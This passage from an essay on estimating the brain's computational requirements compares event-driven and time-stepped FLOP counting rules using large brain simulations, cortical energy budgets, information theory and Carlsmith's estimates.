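In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (September 2026) describe a much larger, human-scale simulation, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in China. When a spike arrives, the program processes only the synapses of the neuron that fired. Feng and colleagues say that spike delivery is limited mainly by memory, because each memory read comes with very little calculation.

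CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The 24.44 × 10¹⁵ figure measures how fast the computer worked, so it should not be treated as an estimate of the brain's computation, even though it falls within Carlsmith's range. The same simulation could run at half that speed and take twice as long. The FLOP/s needed for real time is the sustained speed multiplied by the number of seconds the computer takes per simulated second.

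Much of the engineering in CerebroSim reduces work that neither counting rule includes. The average spike message is 357 bytes, but the network is most efficient with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. An older method sent messages to every process, and each process discarded the spikes it didn't need. Combining small messages and sending them only where they were needed made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster.

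The program can also save memory by recreating synapses that never change instead of storing them. Whenever a spike arrives, it generates each synapse's weight, delay and target from the same random seed. In a test on part of the brain model, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. A computer with more memory could look up the values instead, so the calculations that recreate them don't belong in an estimate of what the brain model requires. The method wouldn't work for synapses that learn, because their weights depend on their history.

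Detailed neuron models increase the share of computation that goes to neurons rather than synapses. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It reached an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 3 × 10⁵ in CerebroSim. The two simulations may have run at different speeds relative to biology, which affects the ratio. But most of the difference probably comes from the neuron models, since the mouse simulation has only about 2,900 synapses per neuron.

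Bossard and colleagues give another example of how much computing time detailed models take. Simulating ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of part of the rat cortex took about six days on clusters with 120 CPUs, or roughly 860 times longer than real time. A model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, needed about 200 core-hours on 768 cores to simulate ten seconds. If it used all the cores throughout, it ran about 90 times slower than real time.

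## What the brain pays for, and what the estimate is meant to measure

The speed of a simulation depends partly on how engineers build computers, so it is weak evidence about what the brain's work requires. The brain's energy use looks like a more direct test. It would seem to favour an event-driven count if silent neurons used almost no energy, and a time-stepped count if they used as much as active ones.

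### Energy at rest and energy for spikes

Lennie's energy budget for human cortex, which limits the average firing rate, also divides the energy by purpose:

| Use | Share of cortical energy |
|---|---|
| Resting potentials of neurons | 28% |
| Resting potentials of glia (support cells) | 10% |
| Spikes and the synaptic activity they cause | 13% |
| Transport inside cells, chemical signalling within them and general upkeep | About half |

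A resting neuron uses energy because its membrane leaks. Sodium ions drift in, potassium ions drift out, and the pumps keep moving them back. Lennie calculated the energy used for spikes by subtracting this resting energy from the pumps' total. He thought he might have underestimated the resting energy, in which case the true share for spikes is below 13%.

Just over half of a spike's energy goes on the currents it causes at receiving synapses, and a third goes on sending it down the axon. Lennie's figures also give a neuron's energy use at any average firing rate r, in ATP molecules per second:

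8.6 × 10⁸ + 2.4 × 10⁹ × r

This has the same form as the mixed count, with one term for elapsed time and one for spikes. The two terms are equal at a firing rate of 0.36 Hz.

Dividing a neuron's energy use by Lennie's 17,500 synapses per neuron gives about 137,000 ATP molecules for each synaptic event and 49 for each silent millisecond at a synapse. A time-stepped count with 1 ms steps weights the two equally, although the event uses about 2,800 times as much energy. At Lennie's average rate of 0.16 Hz, this count is more than 6,000 times an event-driven one, while a neuron's resting and spiking energy together are only about three times its spiking energy. The cortex's total energy use is only about eight times what spikes use.

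Energy use in the visual cortex also rises less steeply than firing. When people go from darkness to watching a flickering pattern, the area's glucose use rises by about 50%. Lennie calculates that this increase would be enough to raise its neurons' average firing rate from zero to 0.80 Hz, five times his average for the whole cortex.

Budgets for rats give resting potentials a much smaller share. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how many ions cross the membrane in each process and how much ATP the pumps need to move them back. They assigned 47% of the signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the chemical messenger's effects on receiving cells, and 13% to resting potentials.

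Later measurements showed that mammalian spikes use less energy than this. Attwell and Laughlin had relied on a figure from the squid's giant axon, where sodium flows in while potassium flows out, so a spike takes four times the minimum amount of sodium. In the main excitatory cells of mammalian cortex, it takes only 1.24 times the minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used the new figure, which cut the estimated energy for spikes by 69%. In the updated budget, spikes take 21% of signalling energy, receptors on the receiving cells 50%, and resting potentials 20%. The same correction would raise Lennie's estimate of the average firing rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz, because he attributes most of the energy per spike to synapses.

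The resting shares differ mainly because the firing rates differ. Both rat budgets assume an average of 4 Hz, while Lennie's implies 0.16 Hz. The table below gives the resting share of signalling energy recalculated at three rates, with energy per spike held constant.

| Budget | 0.16 Hz | 1 Hz | 4 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin, rat | 79% | 37% | 13% |
| Howarth and colleagues, rat | 86% | 50% | 20% |
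| Lennie, human | 75% | 33% | 11% |

The three energy budgets are fairly close at any given firing rate. At the rates Carlsmith uses, 0.1 to 1 Hz, maintaining resting potentials uses at least a third of signalling energy.

### Upkeep, readiness or computation

Researchers disagree about whether the resting energy counts as signalling. Howarth and colleagues include it, but *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) groups it with the cell's general upkeep as non-signalling.

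Resting energy seems to depend more on the area of leaky membrane than on the number of synapses, which suggests that most of it isn't for computation at synapses. Jamadar and colleagues put resting potentials at 20% of all energy use in grey matter, which contains the synapses, but 58% in white matter, which consists mainly of long axons. Howarth and colleagues find a similar pattern in the cerebellum's granule cells. These cells have only about four excitatory inputs each, but they use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain their resting potentials, mostly because each has a long axon.

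Some of this energy keeps the neuron ready to compute, since without the pumps it would soon be unable to fire. This is similar to a computer's idle power, which the machine needs in order to respond but which doesn't correspond to any particular operation.

The leak also has a computational role. It makes the membrane potential decay, so two inputs add up fully only if they arrive close together. A leakier membrane loses the effect of its inputs faster and uses more energy at rest. But the decay is a property of the whole neuron, so counting the leak as computation would support including the neuron term in a mixed count, but not an update for every silent synapse.

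Some spikes don't serve the current task. Jamadar and colleagues report that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5%. The rest of the brain's glucose use supports upkeep and ongoing activity, such as memory consolidation. They also describe an argument that neurons with much less background activity would respond slowly when a task began. An event-driven count of all the brain's spikes therefore includes some that keep the brain ready for other tasks.

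### Why energy shares don't convert into FLOPs

A larger share of energy doesn't mean a larger share of operations. Howarth and colleagues' correction cut the estimated energy for spikes by more than two-thirds, but that was no reason to change the number of FLOPs per spike.

The share of energy that goes to computation also depends on what a researcher calls computation. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) treat spikes as communication and look for the design that gives the most bits of information per joule. They estimate that cortical computation uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. The published version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021), puts the ratio at 35. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had assigned 99.998%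 of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000. Much of that difference probably comes from different definitions of computation and different simplifying assumptions.

Energy use is also a poor guide to how much arithmetic a computer does, because moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

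An estimator could try to get round this by assuming a standard energy per bit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information in blowflies. Jamadar and colleagues put the human brain's power at about 17 watts, which at that rate would be enough for 3.4 × 10¹⁴ bits per second. A bit of visual information isn't an arithmetic operation, so this isn't an estimate of FLOP/s, even though the number would be plausible as one. The energy per bit also varies greatly between brain regions and types of neuron.

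Energy can still set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 17 watts allows at most about 6 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Carlsmith uses this kind of limit to bound the FLOP/s that the brain's tasks could require. He doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

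This limit can't be used to choose between the counting rules, because the corrected time-stepped total for Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, is below it if a FLOP corresponds to fewer than about 600 erasures. The limit is also very loose, because Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as physics requires.

### How much information silence carries

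A defender of the time-stepped count could argue that silence also carries information to the receiving neuron. In each millisecond, a synapse either receives a spike or doesn't, so it seems to receive 1,000 messages per second.

A thousand yes-or-no messages carry 1,000 bits only if both answers are equally likely, which would require an average of 500 spikes per second. At 1 Hz, the probability p of a spike in a given millisecond is 0.001, and "no spike" is almost always the answer. If each millisecond is independent of the others, the average information in one is its entropy:

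H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the spike term is 0.00997 bits and the silence term is 0.00144 bits. They add up to 0.0114 bits per millisecond, or 11.4 bits per second. Spikes contribute about ten of those bits, because picking out one millisecond in a thousand takes about ten bits. The silent milliseconds contribute the other 1.4.

A spike train that averages 1 Hz has an entropy of at most 11.4 bits per second when time is divided into 1 ms bins. The maximum is 14.7 bits per second at the same rate with 0.1 ms bins, and 81 bits per second at 10 Hz with 1 ms bins. Any regularity in the spike train lowers the entropy, and random spikes add to it even if they give the receiving neuron no information.

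Other estimates are similar. Levy and Calvert's 2020 calculation implies more than 7 bits per second per neuron. The essay *Brain Efficiency* assumes an average of 10 bits per second for the brain's wiring, though it notes that some neurons transmit up to 90.

A long silence can be informative. If a neuron fires at random at an average of 1 Hz, the chance of no spikes in a given five seconds is only 0.7%, so that silence carries 7.2 bits. But a program can represent the whole silence by a single number, its length, instead of processing 5,000 one-millisecond time steps without a spike.

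But limited information doesn't by itself limit computation. A 600-digit number contains only about 2,000 bits, but finding its prime factors can take more work than any ordinary computer could finish. A weather model can compute for hours after receiving its last observation. Similarly, a synapse could go through a complicated internal process after a single spike.

The 11.4 bits also don't include the voltage and calcium around the synapse, which can change while the sending neuron is silent. So silent steps may still need computation, depending on what happens inside the synapse and the receiving neuron.

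### Sufficient, faithful and equivalent computation

Some of the disagreement about counting comes from using one number to answer three questions:

- **Sufficient computation:** how many operations would be enough for a machine to perform the brain's tasks?
- **Faithful computation:** how many operations would a simulation need to reproduce the brain's activity?
- **Equivalent computation:** how many operations does the brain itself perform?

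Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He doesn't claim to have found the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. He also points out that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

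If the estimate is meant to measure how much computation is sufficient for the brain's tasks, the event-driven count fits better, or the mixed count where neurons need regular updates. If a program can skip silent synapses and still perform the task, the skipped operations weren't necessary. Nobody has built a brain model that performs human tasks, so a proponent of time-stepping can fairly doubt that the smaller count is enough, but nobody has shown that the time-stepped count for the same simple synapses is enough either. Even the event-driven count could be too high, because an artificial network might do the same tasks without simulating spikes at all.

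For faithful computation, the right count depends on what the simulation has to reproduce. If it only has to reproduce spikes and learned weights, a program can use closed-form updates wherever they exist. But suppose a scientist wants a record of the conductance of all 10¹⁴ synapses at every millisecond. The record would contain 10¹⁷ numbers per second, and a program that calculates each one separately needs at least 10¹⁷ operations per second. The time-stepped count is then right because the scientist asked for a value at every time step.

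A proponent of event-driven counting would reply that a simulation doesn't need a full record of each synapse's state, because it can store the state at the last spike and calculate a later value only when needed. This works for exponential decay, but not for processes that have no closed-form solution, such as Benna and Fusi's synapses with random rounding. The case for time-stepping is strongest for such processes, provided that their details matter to the simulation's purpose.

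A simulation can't be expected to match a real brain exactly over long periods, because it would always contain errors at least as large as the single changed spike that reorganised activity in Izhikevich and Edelman's network. It can realistically reproduce only the right patterns and statistics, which makes it harder to argue that every small change at every silent synapse has to be computed.

Equivalent computation is the hardest to define, because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith says his best guess of around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is not uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. Event-driven counting has one advantage here, because spikes are real, separate events that a researcher could count, at least in principle, without choosing a time step. But the number of FLOPs per spike would still come from a model.

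Currents flow, channels open and close, and voltages change in neurons all the time, so a proponent of time-stepping can object that counting spikes leaves out most of what neurons physically do. But these continuous processes have no natural step. A program can use one exponential or hundreds of short steps to calculate how a membrane loses its charge, and a molecular model would follow vast numbers of ions. All of these describe the same membrane, and no measurement of it could show how many operations it "really" performed.

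*Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) raises the related problem that the relevant unit of computation is unclear. It could be the cell, the synapse or the receptor, and each has its own timescale.

Signal theory can partly justify a choice of time step. If a signal contains no frequencies above some limit, samples taken at just over twice that limit describe it completely. A membrane potential with nothing above 500 Hz would therefore need about 1,000 samples per second, which corresponds to a 1 ms step. But someone first has to decide which faster fluctuations to ignore, and a synaptic weight that changes over minutes would need far fewer samples than a voltage. The number of samples also doesn't measure how many operations produced the signal, and that quantity may have no single value until someone chooses a model of the brain.
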